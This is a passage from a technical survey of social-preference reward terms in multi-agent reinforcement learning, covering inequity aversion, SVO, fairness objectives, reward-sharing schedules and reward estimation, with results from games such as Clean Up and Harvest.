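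With equal weights, the agent values rewards of 8 and 2 at 5 when ρ = 1, about 4 when ρ is near 0, and 3.2 when ρ = −1. Each value is the reward that, if both agents received it, the agent would find just as good as the 8 and 2 split. At ρ = −1, for example, it would accept a fall in the total from 10 to 6.4 if both agents then got 3.2.

| Objective | Value to the agent with 8 | Value to the agent with 2 | Value to each if both get 5 |
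|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Equal-weight sum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SVO mixture, 45° | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| SVO target, 45°, w = 0.2 | 7.89 | 1.89 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, a = 5, b = 0.05 | 7.7 | −28 | 5 |
| Constant elasticity, ρ near 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Constant elasticity, ρ = −1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5 |

Of these objectives, only constant elasticity with ρ below 1 gives the agent with 8 a reason to move to an equal split. The two sums leave it indifferent. Under the SVO target and inequity aversion, it does better by keeping its 8, because the penalty for being ahead is too small at these weights.

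### Inequity aversion in games played over time

A guilt weight of 0.05 nevertheless had a large effect in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, because of how they adapted the model to longer games. Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares rewards that arrive together. In Clean Up, one agent eats an apple now and another eats one ten steps later, so a step-by-step comparison would register inequality even between agents that eat equally often. (An SVO mixture doesn't have this difficulty, because weighted rewards add up to the same total whenever they arrive.)

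Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed reward traces. Each agent j has a trace e, updated at every step t by

eⱼᵗ = γλ × eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The envy and guilt penalties use the differences between traces, while the agent's own environment reward enters the objective unsmoothed.

The guilt penalty for an apple therefore continues after the agent eats it. If γλ is 0.975, the apple adds 1 to the agent's trace at first, 0.975 at the next step, and 40 in total over all steps. With a guilt weight of 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of all the others receives penalties for the apple that total 2 before discounting, which is twice the apple's reward.

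The experiments, published in 2018, used groups of five agents in Clean Up and Harvest. Each agent saw a 15 × 15 window of the map and every player's smoothed reward. The agents learned with A3C, a policy gradient algorithm that trained each agent on 24 copies of the game at once.

Hughes and colleagues also checked the agents' preferences in three simpler games, in which two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

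- **Dictate apples.** One agent has all the apples and can send those it hasn't eaten to the other.
- **Give apples.** The richer agent can create extra apples for the poorer one at no cost to itself.
- **Take apples.** The poorer agent can destroy the richer one's remaining apples and gains none of them.

Selfish agents never pressed the button in any of the three. Guilt-averse agents pressed it in the first two, even where giving reduced their own reward. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples.

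In Clean Up, groups of only guilt-averse agents achieved a high collective return, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. A guilt-averse agent receives a penalty when it eats more apples than the others, and the quickest way to reduce that penalty is to clean, which produces apples for the rest.

Guilt helped only when a large proportion of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues' simplified model of a large group offers a possible explanation. A defector's guilt penalty applies only to agents that earn less than it does, so the penalty grows with the number of cooperators. In the short term, cooperating is better than defecting only if the share of cooperators exceeds 1 divided by the guilt weight. If the weight is effectively 2, as in the apple example, more than half the group must cooperate. When only a few agents in a selfish group have guilt, they end up cleaning for the others.

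Envy did not improve cooperation in Clean Up. If nobody cleans, everyone earns zero, so there is nothing to envy. An agent that starts cleaning lets its co-players earn rewards while it earns none, which increases its envy. It can fine the free-riders, but a fine doesn't make cleaning any more rewarding.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt helped only slightly, because an agent's lead over the others depends on the arrangement of the remaining apples, which changes quickly and makes the penalty a noisy signal for learning restraint. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined those who overharvested, so they learned to hold back and the apples lasted longer.

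Because of this policing, the agents' collective return rose far less than the number of apples they ate. Each successful fine removes 51 points from the group, as many as eating 51 apples adds.

Mohamed and colleagues recently found that when inequity-averse agents had to estimate one another's rewards, they did no better in Harvest than self-interested PPO agents.

### Why the timing of the penalty matters

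Hughes and colleagues also delayed the social penalties. With the delay, guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and envy no longer helped in Harvest.

Delaying the penalties barely changes their total. If inequity aversion worked only by making cooperation the better choice overall, a learner that could trace every consequence to its cause would still learn to cooperate with delayed penalties. The agents did not, which suggests that they relied on the penalty arriving alongside the act that caused it.

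This points to credit assignment over time, the problem of connecting an act with its delayed effects. In Harvest, an envious agent has a reason to fine a co-player as soon as it pulls ahead, so the loss comes soon after the overharvesting and long before the apples fail to grow back. In Clean Up, the guilt penalty begins while the free-rider is still eating. If the penalty arrives late, the agent may be doing something else by then, and training discourages the wrong action.

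Unlike potential-based shaping, inequity aversion changes the agent's objective as well as the timing of its rewards. The delay experiment doesn't show that timing alone would have been enough, but it does mean that a preference that looks right in a payoff matrix can fail in training if its signal comes too late.

### Testing altruism and fairness together

Wei and colleagues apply the constant-elasticity formula to returns, meaning each agent's discounted rewards from the current step onwards, rather than to smoothed traces of rewards already received. An agent that cleans now can therefore get credit for apples that its co-player eats later. They update each agent's policy using the formula's output in place of the agent's own return.

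The paper appeared online in July 2026, but its reference is to a conference held in May 2022, so the experiments are probably four years older than the posting. The experiments compared the new objective with self-interested reward, a reward shared equally by both agents, and inequity aversion. All agents learned using advantage actor-critic, a relative of A3C.

The main test was a two-agent version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The altruistic and fair agents had α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times for 50,000 episodes and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

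| Objective | Collective return per 1,000 steps | Equality | Runs in which both clean | Runs in which one cleans | Runs in which neither cleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared reward | 180 | 0.06 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Self-interest | 120 | 0.34 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Agents with a shared reward cleaned almost as often as the altruistic and fair ones, but one agent did all the cleaning and their return was 42% lower. Unlike the constant-elasticity objective, a shared reward gives neither agent a reason to care who cleans or who eats. For example, if one agent eats ten apples and the other none, the constant-elasticity objective with α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2 gives a value of 0.02 to the agent that ate and 1.7 to the other, while an equal split gives 5 to each.

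When the beam worked reliably, both agents cleaned in six of the ten runs. The dilemma was also milder than with five agents, because one agent always cleaned even in self-interested pairs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the objective spreads work and reward than that it gets agents to clean at all.

In Harvest, the altruistic and fair agents, now with ρ = 0.6, earned 720 per 1,000 steps. Agents with a shared reward earned 580, selfish ones 490 and inequity-averse ones 430. The last three methods improved early in training and then got worse as the agents learned to strip the field. Each method had only one run, all with the same random seed, so this ranking is weak evidence.

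Wei and colleagues then varied the two parameters separately. In Clean Up, raising the altruism parameter α from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the amount of cleaning, though at the top of the range one agent again did most of the work and the rewards became very unequal. Lowering the fairness parameter ρ from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed the amount of cleaning, but it led the agents to divide both the work and the apples more evenly.

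Fairness was much less useful in Harvest, where rewards were already nearly equal. With five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. At ρ = −10 the harvest improved, but the agents still overharvested. Agents can share rewards equally and still strip the field, so a designer facing this kind of dilemma needs a term that values how much others get rather than a preference for equality.

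### When agents have unequal opportunities

Penalties for inequality are based on the assumption that a gap in rewards reflects a difference in behaviour. If the gap exists because one agent has better opportunities, the penalties can punish agents for doing the right thing.

Demir and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. The defector looks like the victim when raw sentences are compared, so envy would push it to harm the cooperator further.

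They then tested a Harvest game with ten agents, where five received a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five received 1.5. In this version, the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind however they behaved. Their penalties were so high that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected all the remaining apples. With a 45° SVO target, the low-reward agents learned to shoot the high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent narrowed the gap.

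Demir and colleagues' remedy is to judge each agent against its own range. They rescale its trace e to

(e − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

before making any comparison. On the same principle, the defector in the prison example scores 1 and the cooperator 0, which correctly identifies who gained from the exchange. They also gave larger social weights to agents whose actions affect the environment more, and let agents learn about one another's rewards locally.

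With these changes, both types in Harvest cooperated, and the low-reward agents no longer targeted the others. The method also helped in Coins, a game with one red and one blue agent. An agent gets a reward for picking up any coin, but the other agent is penalised if the coin was its colour. When the two agents' coins had different values, selfish agents took every coin and averaged zero reward, while agents with the rescaled inequity aversion learned to collect only their own colour.

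The rescaling can count lasting poverty as success, because an agent that has never had more than one apple at a time reaches its maximum score with that one apple. It is suitable when the designer regards the differences between agents as legitimate or unavoidable. If the aim is to compensate agents for bad luck, it is better to compare raw rewards.

Another approach changes the learning update instead of the reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) tests its method in a Clean Up game where two of the four agents always start near the apples and the other two near the waste. The method brought the four agents' returns close together, and the lowest return was higher than under any of the methods it was compared with.

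*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compares several ideas of fairness in a single game. Each agent can gather berries of only one colour, some colours are more plentiful than others, and agents can throw berries to one another. After every step, an agent receives a bonus if a measure of the group's welfare improved and a penalty if it worsened. The utilitarian version uses total welfare, maximin uses the welfare of the worst-off agent, and the egalitarian version uses the distance from perfect equality. A combined version averages the three signals.

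| Social term | Total berries | Fewest held by any agent | Inequality (Gini index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 2.06 | 0.43 |
| Utilitarian | 77.1 | 1.96 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 79.5 | 2.09 | 0.42 |
| Egalitarian | 65.8 | 3.23 | 0.38 |
| Combined | 78.6 | 2.81 | 0.37 |

The egalitarian term helped the poorest agent most but reduced the total below the selfish level. Maximin produced the highest total but barely helped the worst-off agent, even though it measured only that agent's welfare. One possible reason is that the signal records only the direction of a change, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one. The combination came first or second on all three measures. These preliminary results come from one game, but they suggest that a social term may not improve the quantity it is meant to improve.

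### Rewards for kinds of act

All the terms so far depend on what the agents receive. A designer can also reward or penalise the act itself. Such a reward is not strictly an other-regarding preference, because it doesn't depend on how anyone else fares, but it serves the same purpose. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, compared both kinds in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Their moral rewards replace the game's payoffs as the agent's objective:

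- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Equality:** 1 − |own − other| / (own + other).
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against a partner whose previous move was to cooperate, and 0 otherwise.
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating, whatever the partner does.

If one agent gets 8 and the other gets 2, both receive a utilitarian reward of 10 or an equality reward of 0.4. The other two rewards can't be calculated from the outcome alone. For example, the deontological reward for the agent that got 8 is −5 if it defected on a partner that had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise.

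An act-based reward needs no information about other agents' rewards, and it arrives at the same step as the act, which avoids the delay that made inequity aversion fail. But the designer has to define the act in advance. This is easy in a game with two buttons and much harder in Harvest, where eating an apple is harmless in a full patch and destructive in a nearly empty one.

Tennant and colleagues placed 16 agents in each population, eight of one type and one of each other type. The types included selfish agents and four kinds of antisocial agent. In every episode, each agent saw everyone's last move, chose a partner, and played one round with that partner. The agents learned over 30,000 episodes in each of 20 runs per population.

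Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70% cooperation. The kind agents began cooperating sooner, but the utilitarian ones didn't go back to defecting. Equality agents never learned to cooperate fully, because mutual defection gives both players a payoff of 1, which earns the full equality reward. Inequity aversion has the same weakness, because it doesn't penalize outcomes that leave two agents equally badly off.

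The deontological agents learned very early to cooperate almost all the time, but a population with a majority of them reached only 60% cooperation. They tended to choose aggressive partners, which then repeatedly defected against them.

Tennant and colleagues' reward gives these agents no reason to avoid exploitation, since it does not include the game's payoffs. It may even make defectors safer partners, because the agents acted at random in 5% of rounds, and an accidental defection brought the penalty of 5 only if the partner had cooperated in its previous move.

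## Setting its strength and deciding which agents have it

After choosing a social term, a designer still has to decide how strong to make it and which agents should have it. Payoff calculations give the smallest weight that makes cooperation worthwhile, but they do not show how large the weight can be before agents stop learning well, or what happens when everyone in a group has the same strong preference.

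### Why a heavy weight makes learning harder

Co-players' rewards add noise to an agent's objective. If an agent walks into a wall just as a co-player finds a full patch of apples, training makes walking into walls slightly more likely.

With enough experience these accidents average out. In the earlier two-agent example, an agent with α = 0.5 needed about twice as much experience as a selfish one, and the same model extends to larger groups. Suppose n agents have rewards that vary independently and by the same amount. One of them is learning a skill that affects only its own reward, such as steering towards apples, and it maximises (1 − α) × own reward + α × others' average reward. Compared with a selfish agent, the experience it needs is multiplied by about

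1 + (α / (1 − α))² / (n − 1)

A team reward counts every agent equally, so α is (n − 1)/n and the multiplier is n. In a group of seven, each agent needs seven times as much experience as a selfish one. For groups of that size, Willis and colleagues estimated thresholds of 0.71 in Harvest and 0.75 in Clean Up, which give multipliers of only 2 and 2.5. This may be why their agents did better at those weights than with a team reward. At very high weights in Clean Up, one of their five runs also became unstable.

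The problem is probably worse than in the model. In Clean Up, all the apples depend on the same river, so co-players' rewards rise and fall together and the noise in them cancels out less.

Group size also affects how tempting selfish behaviour is. When Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in Harvest, groups of two to four sustained a good harvest in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. An agent that takes too many apples bears only its own share of the later loss, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Agents in larger groups therefore need to put more weight on others' rewards, but the resulting reward is also harder to learn from as the group grows.

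A heavily shared reward can also lead to the lazy agent problem, where some agents stop doing the task because they are rewarded for others' work and their own effort makes very little difference to their reward. If an agent's clumsy early attempts hinder a more skilled co-player, the shared reward may even fall, so the agent learns to stay out of the way. In the two-agent Clean Up experiments by Wei and colleagues, one agent in every shared-reward pair left all the cleaning to the other.

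Laziness can even raise the total reward. In Willis and colleagues' version of Harvest, seven agents with a team reward coordinated so badly that they collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone. All seven would have received more if six had stayed in an empty corner while one harvested. A designer who looks only at the total could end up choosing agents that do nothing.

### Raising the weight during training

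Noise does the most harm while agents still lack basic skills, so one remedy is to start with a low weight and raise it later. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight "team spirit" and writes it as τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ from its own actions and the team's average is ρ̄, its reward is

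rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0, each hero receives only the reward it earned, and at τ = 1 the five heroes split all rewards equally. The last column of the table below applies the simple model above to a team of five.

| Team spirit τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward | Experience needed, compared with selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.02 times |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.8 times |
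| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 times |

OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, because only the team's victory counts. But it found that a lower value early in training reduced the variance of the learning updates, which gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting skills.

The original training run lasted ten months and raised τ from 0.3 to 1. A second run, Rerun, kept τ at 0.3 for the first 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to continue to 1, but Rerun matched the original system's skill before then. Even a team with a common goal could therefore play at champion level without fully sharing its rewards. The schedule also changed other settings, including the learning rate and how far ahead the agents looked, and OpenAI did not claim that any of them were optimal.

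Dota teammates win or lose together, so what a hero learns at a low τ usually remains useful as τ rises. In a social dilemma, agents that start out selfish may learn to strip the field of apples or leave the river dirty, and then have to unlearn it. Willis and colleagues' results suggested that starting from agents that have only played alone can avoid this. In Clean Up, they first trained a single agent with the amount of waste capped, so that any cleaning made some apples grow.

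Willis and colleagues raised the weight for selfish groups in stages. They expressed each stage as the value of an agent's own apple relative to one co-player's apple: 20 to 1, 10 to 1, 5 to 1, 3 to 1, 5 to 2, 2 to 1, and so on down to 1 to 1. The agents trained for 9,000 episodes at each stage.

In Harvest, the group's total averaged 208 at 5 to 1, with a standard deviation of 231, so only some runs had recovered from overharvesting. At 5 to 2, the average was 540 and the standard deviation only 45. Each stage continued from the one before, so the agents had also trained for longer by 5 to 2.

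### Learning selfish and social values separately

Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, kept the weight fixed and changed how the agents learn. Suppose an agent's reward is

(1 − λ) × own reward + λ × everyone's total reward

Its expected return is then the same mixture of two expected returns, its own and the group's. In their method, BAROCCO, the agent learns these separately and mixes them only when it chooses an action or updates its policy. (The total includes the agent's own reward, so λ = 1 means counting everyone equally. With two agents, it corresponds to α = 0.5.)

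The separation lets an agent learn its own return in the ordinary way and the group's return with a team algorithm designed to isolate one agent's contribution. COMA, for example, compares the group's expected return after the agent's action with the average over all the actions it might have taken, holding everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose the group can expect 300 if the agent cleans and 280 if it eats, and the agent does each half the time. The average is 290, so cleaning gets a credit of 10 and eating a credit of −10. A co-player's lucky find adds the same amount to both expected returns and to their average, so it doesn't change the credits.

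Ivanov and colleagues tested BAROCCO in two games, with three runs per setting. In Eldorado, two agents gather food and water and can attack each other to steal supplies. An agent gets a reward of 1 for surviving 1,000 steps and −1 for dying sooner. Selfish agents kept attacking and lived for about 800 steps on average.

With λ = 1, agents trained by policy gradient lived longer on average, but one of them took all the resources. They did best at λ = 0.5, where both survived. Agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, did not have this problem at λ = 1. They stopped fighting once λ rose above 0.3.

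In Harvest, BAROCCO agents gathered over 800 apples, compared with about 200 for selfish ones, but agents trained on a plain mixture of rewards gathered even more with both kinds of learning. Raising λ increased BAROCCO's total but could make the shares less equal. At λ = 0.9, the Q-learning agents collected slightly fewer apples than at λ = 1 but divided them considerably more evenly.

These results are only weak evidence that separate learning solves the noise problem, because the simpler method did better in Harvest and failed in Eldorado for a reason other than noise.

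#### How episode length distorts the incentive

In Eldorado, an agent's episode ends when it dies, so it never receives its share of any penalty its co-player gets later. Suppose one agent dies at step 100 and the other at step 200, with γ = 0.99. Discounted to the start, the two penalties are worth −0.37 and −0.13. The agent that dies first receives only the −0.37, while the other receives both, totalling −0.50. Under a plain shared reward, each agent therefore gains by dying first, and in the experiments they raced to do so. If finishing brought a bonus instead of a penalty, agents would have a reason to delay their own work to be present when the others finished.

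BAROCCO avoids this by combining the agents' predicted returns, including the part that comes after a co-player has left. Both agents then value the outcome at −0.50, and both gain if either lives longer.

Using whole returns also makes it possible to maximise the welfare of the worst-off agent. Suppose two agents take turns collecting a single reward. The lower of their two rewards is 0 at every step, so a step-by-step measure shows no benefit, even though both do well over the episode. In Harvest, plain reward mixing performed very badly when it used the lowest reward at each step. BAROCCO agents that used the lowest return gathered almost as much as those that used the total return, and shared it more evenly.

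#### An upper limit on the weight

Ivanov and colleagues also show that an agent that values another's reward almost as much as its own can sacrifice too much. In their modified Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, but one player has a third option that gives it nothing and the other player 21. A player who chooses this option gives up 10 to raise the total by only 1.

The agents defected at values of λ up to 0.3 and cooperated between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upwards, the player with the third option sacrificed itself. In theory, these switches come at 0.5 and about 0.91. A designer who wants agents to cooperate without ruining themselves for a tiny gain to the group therefore has to keep λ between a lower and an upper limit.

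### Searching for the weight

When a game is too complicated to calculate the weight, designers usually try several, and their choice depends on how they score them. Mohamed and colleagues scored each setting by its average across runs minus the standard deviation, once using collective return and once using Nash welfare. Where the two scores favoured different settings, the one chosen on Nash welfare often had a slightly lower average but varied much less between runs.

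When they reduced how much of the map the agents could see, they searched again for the best setting. They tried the earlier social weights at one third, one and three times their original values, each with two learning rates and two levels of exploration. They then reran the best setting with new random seeds, so that a lucky run during the search could not decide the result.

When agents are meant to behave like people, human data can be used to set how strongly they value others' welfare. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) uses such data to set the strength of a guilt penalty in a game with a safe and a risky choice. In the experiment's social condition, people chose the safe option in 48% of rounds. Agents with the calibrated penalty came closer to that rate than agents whose penalty was weaker or had a weight of 1. However, a human-like weight may not earn a group the most reward.

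Weights can also adapt automatically. According to Willis and colleagues, Gemp and colleagues (2022) use reward transfers to reduce the group's losses at the equilibria agents reach. In 2019, Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved social motivations through selection that worked more slowly than the agents' own learning.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent earns more than an altruist against the same co-player. If each agent adjusted the weight it gives to others' welfare to increase its own environment reward, the weights would therefore tend to fall to zero. To prevent this, the choice of weights has to depend at least partly on how well the group does.

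### Uniform and mixed populations

So far, every agent in a group has had the same preference. In 2020, McKee and colleagues tested whether varying preferences within a group helps, using the version of SVO that gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. Each episode used five agents drawn at random from a population of 30.

For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, four for each target of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with agents' targets drawn from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. HarvestPatch is the version of Harvest with separate apple patches.

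| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
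| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In Clean Up, mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform altruists, and their returns were far more equal. In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists earned the most but had the most unequal returns.

Uniform altruists cannot all meet a 90° target, because some agents have to eat the apples, so they split into many workers and a few eaters. The form of the penalty probably helps keep both groups in their roles. When a worker eats an apple, its reward angle drops well below 90°. McKee and colleagues smoothed rewards over time, so the penalty lasts for many steps. An eater's angle is already low, so another apple adds little to its penalty and still brings a reward of 1.

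The agents also kept these roles whichever agents they were grouped with. If 24 of the 30 always work and six always eat, about 30% of random groups of five contain no eater, and in those groups nobody collects the apples that the workers' cleaning produces. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy agent problem, because the workers have stopped learning to gather apples and do only the work that benefits others.

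The typical agent did better in mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, it was 14.4 against 4.2. (The collective returns in the table seem to be totals for all 30 agents, which would explain why the medians are so much lower.)

McKee and colleagues then watched one mixed population in each game, with an average target of 75°, for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others. In Clean Up, they removed more waste and more often went to clean while apples were still in view. Small differences in preference may therefore help determine which agents work at a given moment, without completely fixing any agent's role.

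However, variety may not be the main reason for the high returns. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the 1,938.5 in Clean Up could come from the target itself. An agent with a 75° target still has a reason to eat, because if it gets nothing while others get something, its reward angle is 90° and it receives a penalty for overshooting. An agent with a 90° target would receive no penalty in that situation.

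Mixed and uniform populations shared only one average target, 45°. There, mixed populations earned 6.3 in Clean Up and 764 in HarvestPatch, while uniform populations earned 1.1 and 666. These differences are small compared with the variation between mixed populations. Among populations with high averages, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch but had no significant effect in Clean Up. A fair test would add uniform populations at 75°.

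Later work supports the finding about uniform preferences more clearly than it supports the benefit of variety. Mohamed and colleagues' altruistic Clean Up agents all had the same preference, and they also left the poorest with nothing.

#### How many agents need the preference

Some dilemmas need only a few cooperators, and others need most of the group. Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish policies in groups of seven. In Clean Up, at least two agents have to clean at the same time to reduce the waste, so the group's total reward jumped when a second cooperator joined. In Harvest, the total rose with each additional cooperator, but a selfish agent always earned more than it would have by cooperating.

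The number of agents that need the preference can also depend on its form. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, guilt helped in Clean Up only when much of the group had it, whereas a single envious agent was enough to improve the harvest. Willis and colleagues suggest using separate weights for each type of agent when agents differ in ability or opportunity.

### Changing the preferences every episode

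Agents that always value others' rewards are easy to exploit. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used social preferences only during training, to teach agents when to cooperate.

At the start of each training episode, Baker's method divides the agents into random groups. Every agent gets random weights on its own reward and the rewards of the others in its group, scaled to add up to 1. For example, an agent that draws 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for its partner maximises two thirds of its own reward plus one third of its partner's.

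Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise differs from agent to agent. An agent may therefore not know whether a co-player shares its interests and may have to judge from the co-player's actions. For testing, Baker removed the reward sharing and the noise, so the agents played the original game for their own rewards alone.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with ordinary selfish training always defected. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had learned reciprocity, which protects an agent from being exploited, as unconditional altruists are.

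Without noise to make the agents uncertain, reciprocity was less stable, and it never appeared when group members also shared rewards almost equally. The agents also needed different information about the weights and some practice against older versions of themselves.

In a three-player version, agents could watch others play before meeting them. They defected more often against co-players they had seen defect, so they had learned to use reputation, but they did not use it reliably.

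Cooperation within a team can come at an outsider's expense. In Baker's Oasis game, three agents compete for food that can support only two. Selfish agents all fought one another and died often. With random preferences, two agents tended to team up and keep the third away from the food. The average reward was higher and deaths were fewer, but in some populations up to 90% of the deaths fell on a single agent.

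Agents trained this way also cooperated in Clean Up and Harvest. Baker tested only small groups and suggests that larger ones might need reward sharing to increase gradually, as it did in OpenAI Five. Other researchers vary the social value orientation (SVO) of an agent's training partners to prepare it for unfamiliar co-players.

### Prosocial agents among selfish ones

Tennant and colleagues (2024) found that the need to be chosen as a partner put only weak pressure on selfish agents to cooperate. In their experiments with 16 moral, selfish and antisocial learners, selfish agents defected almost all the time in most populations, and other agents still chose them about as often as they chose other types.

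When a majority of agents were utilitarian, the selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Utilitarian agents have a reason to cooperate with selfish agents even when those agents defect, because cooperating with a defector gives the pair a total payoff of 4, while defecting too gives 2.

The selfish agent cooperated most, about 40% of the time, when most of the others cared about equality. This may be because an equality agent gains by matching what it expects its partner to do, so a selfish agent that keeps defecting is more likely to meet defection in return.

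Prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones. The deontological agents, which tended to choose aggressive partners, earned the least. An unconditional preference is therefore safest when the designer controls every agent. If selfish agents may join the group, part of the help agents give should depend on how the others behave.

### A procedure for choosing the weight and the mix

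1. Train one agent alone, then a selfish group of the intended size. If nothing improves when the agents start to share rewards, as in Externality Mushrooms, leave the social term out.
2. Starting from agents that have only played alone, try increasing weights, with several runs for each. Adjust the learning rate and exploration at the same time.
3. Keep the smallest weight whose results are not clearly worse than the best. Judge by Nash welfare and by variation between runs as well as by the total.
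4. If a few agents take most of the reward, try a lower weight, a fairness term or a spread of weights. Compare any mixed group with a uniform one that has the same average weight.
5. Replace some agents with selfish ones and compare what each type earns.
6. Repeat the search if the group size or the agents' view of the game changes, and confirm the final choice with new random seeds.

Some failures point to a particular mistake. The case of poorer agents that stop moving or attack richer ones comes from Demir and colleagues.

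| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are slow to learn basic skills | Too much weight too early | Start lower and raise the weight later |
| Agents have the skills but behave selfishly | Weight below the threshold | Raise the weight |
| Some runs end in cooperation and others in collapse | Weight close to the threshold | Raise the weight slightly and add runs |
| The total is high but the poorest agent gets almost nothing | Strong altruism in every agent | Lower or vary the weights, or add a fairness term |
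| Poorer agents stop moving or attack richer ones | Inequality penalties where opportunities differ | Judge each agent against its own range of rewards |
| Agents end their episodes early or put off finishing | Others' later rewards stop counting when an agent leaves | Include others' predicted returns after it leaves |
| Selfish co-players earn much more than prosocial ones | Help that doesn't depend on the co-player's behaviour | Train agents to respond to what co-players do |

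## Estimating how well other agents are doing

To calculate a social term, an agent needs to know how much reward the others are getting. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues let their agents see this directly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere. Rival carmakers, for example, have no reason to let their cars share their objectives with one another. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes the same obstacle and argues that the usual alternative, inferring others' rewards from their behaviour, is too complex and slow.

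### Judging others by one's own rewards

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues published a simpler solution, in which an agent learns which events bring it reward and then looks for those events in what happens to its co-players. People do something similar when they watch someone eat. They can't see how rewarding the meal is for that person, but they can estimate it from their own experience of eating.

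During training, each agent receives every co-player's observations and actions, but only its own reward. It fits a model f that predicts its reward from what it observed (o), what it did (a) and what it observed next (o′), by minimising the squared error

½ ( f(o, a, o′) − own reward )²

The agent puts a co-player's observations and action into the same model it uses to predict its own reward. The model outputs the reward the agent would have expected in the co-player's place, which Mohamed and colleagues call a self-referenced estimate. After training, each agent acts on its own observation alone.

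One model can estimate every agent's reward because each agent's observation shows the map centred on that agent. An apple that disappears from the centre of the view looks the same whoever ate it. The estimate matches the co-player's real reward if the agents get the same reward for the same events, the observations show those events, and the agent making the estimate has been in similar situations itself.

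When the observations don't determine the co-player's reward, the model predicts an average, which can distort a penalty for inequality. Suppose an agent has 0.5 and its co-player has either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The agent is ahead by 0.5 half the time, so the guilt penalty should depend on an average lead of 0.25. If the agent compares its reward with the co-player's average of 0.5 instead, the calculated penalty is zero.

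Once an agent settles into cleaning, it soon has no recent examples of eating apples, so its model could become worse at predicting the reward for eating one. To prevent this, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own past transitions with a nonzero reward and keeps training the model on them. The social term also stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model is still inaccurate.

The agent then uses these estimates in place of the true rewards in an ordinary social term. It adds them up into a smoothed trace for each co-player, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues tried three social terms: inequity aversion, the SVO mixture, and a purely benevolent term that adds a multiple of the co-players' average trace.

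### Using the estimates in the reward or in the policy update

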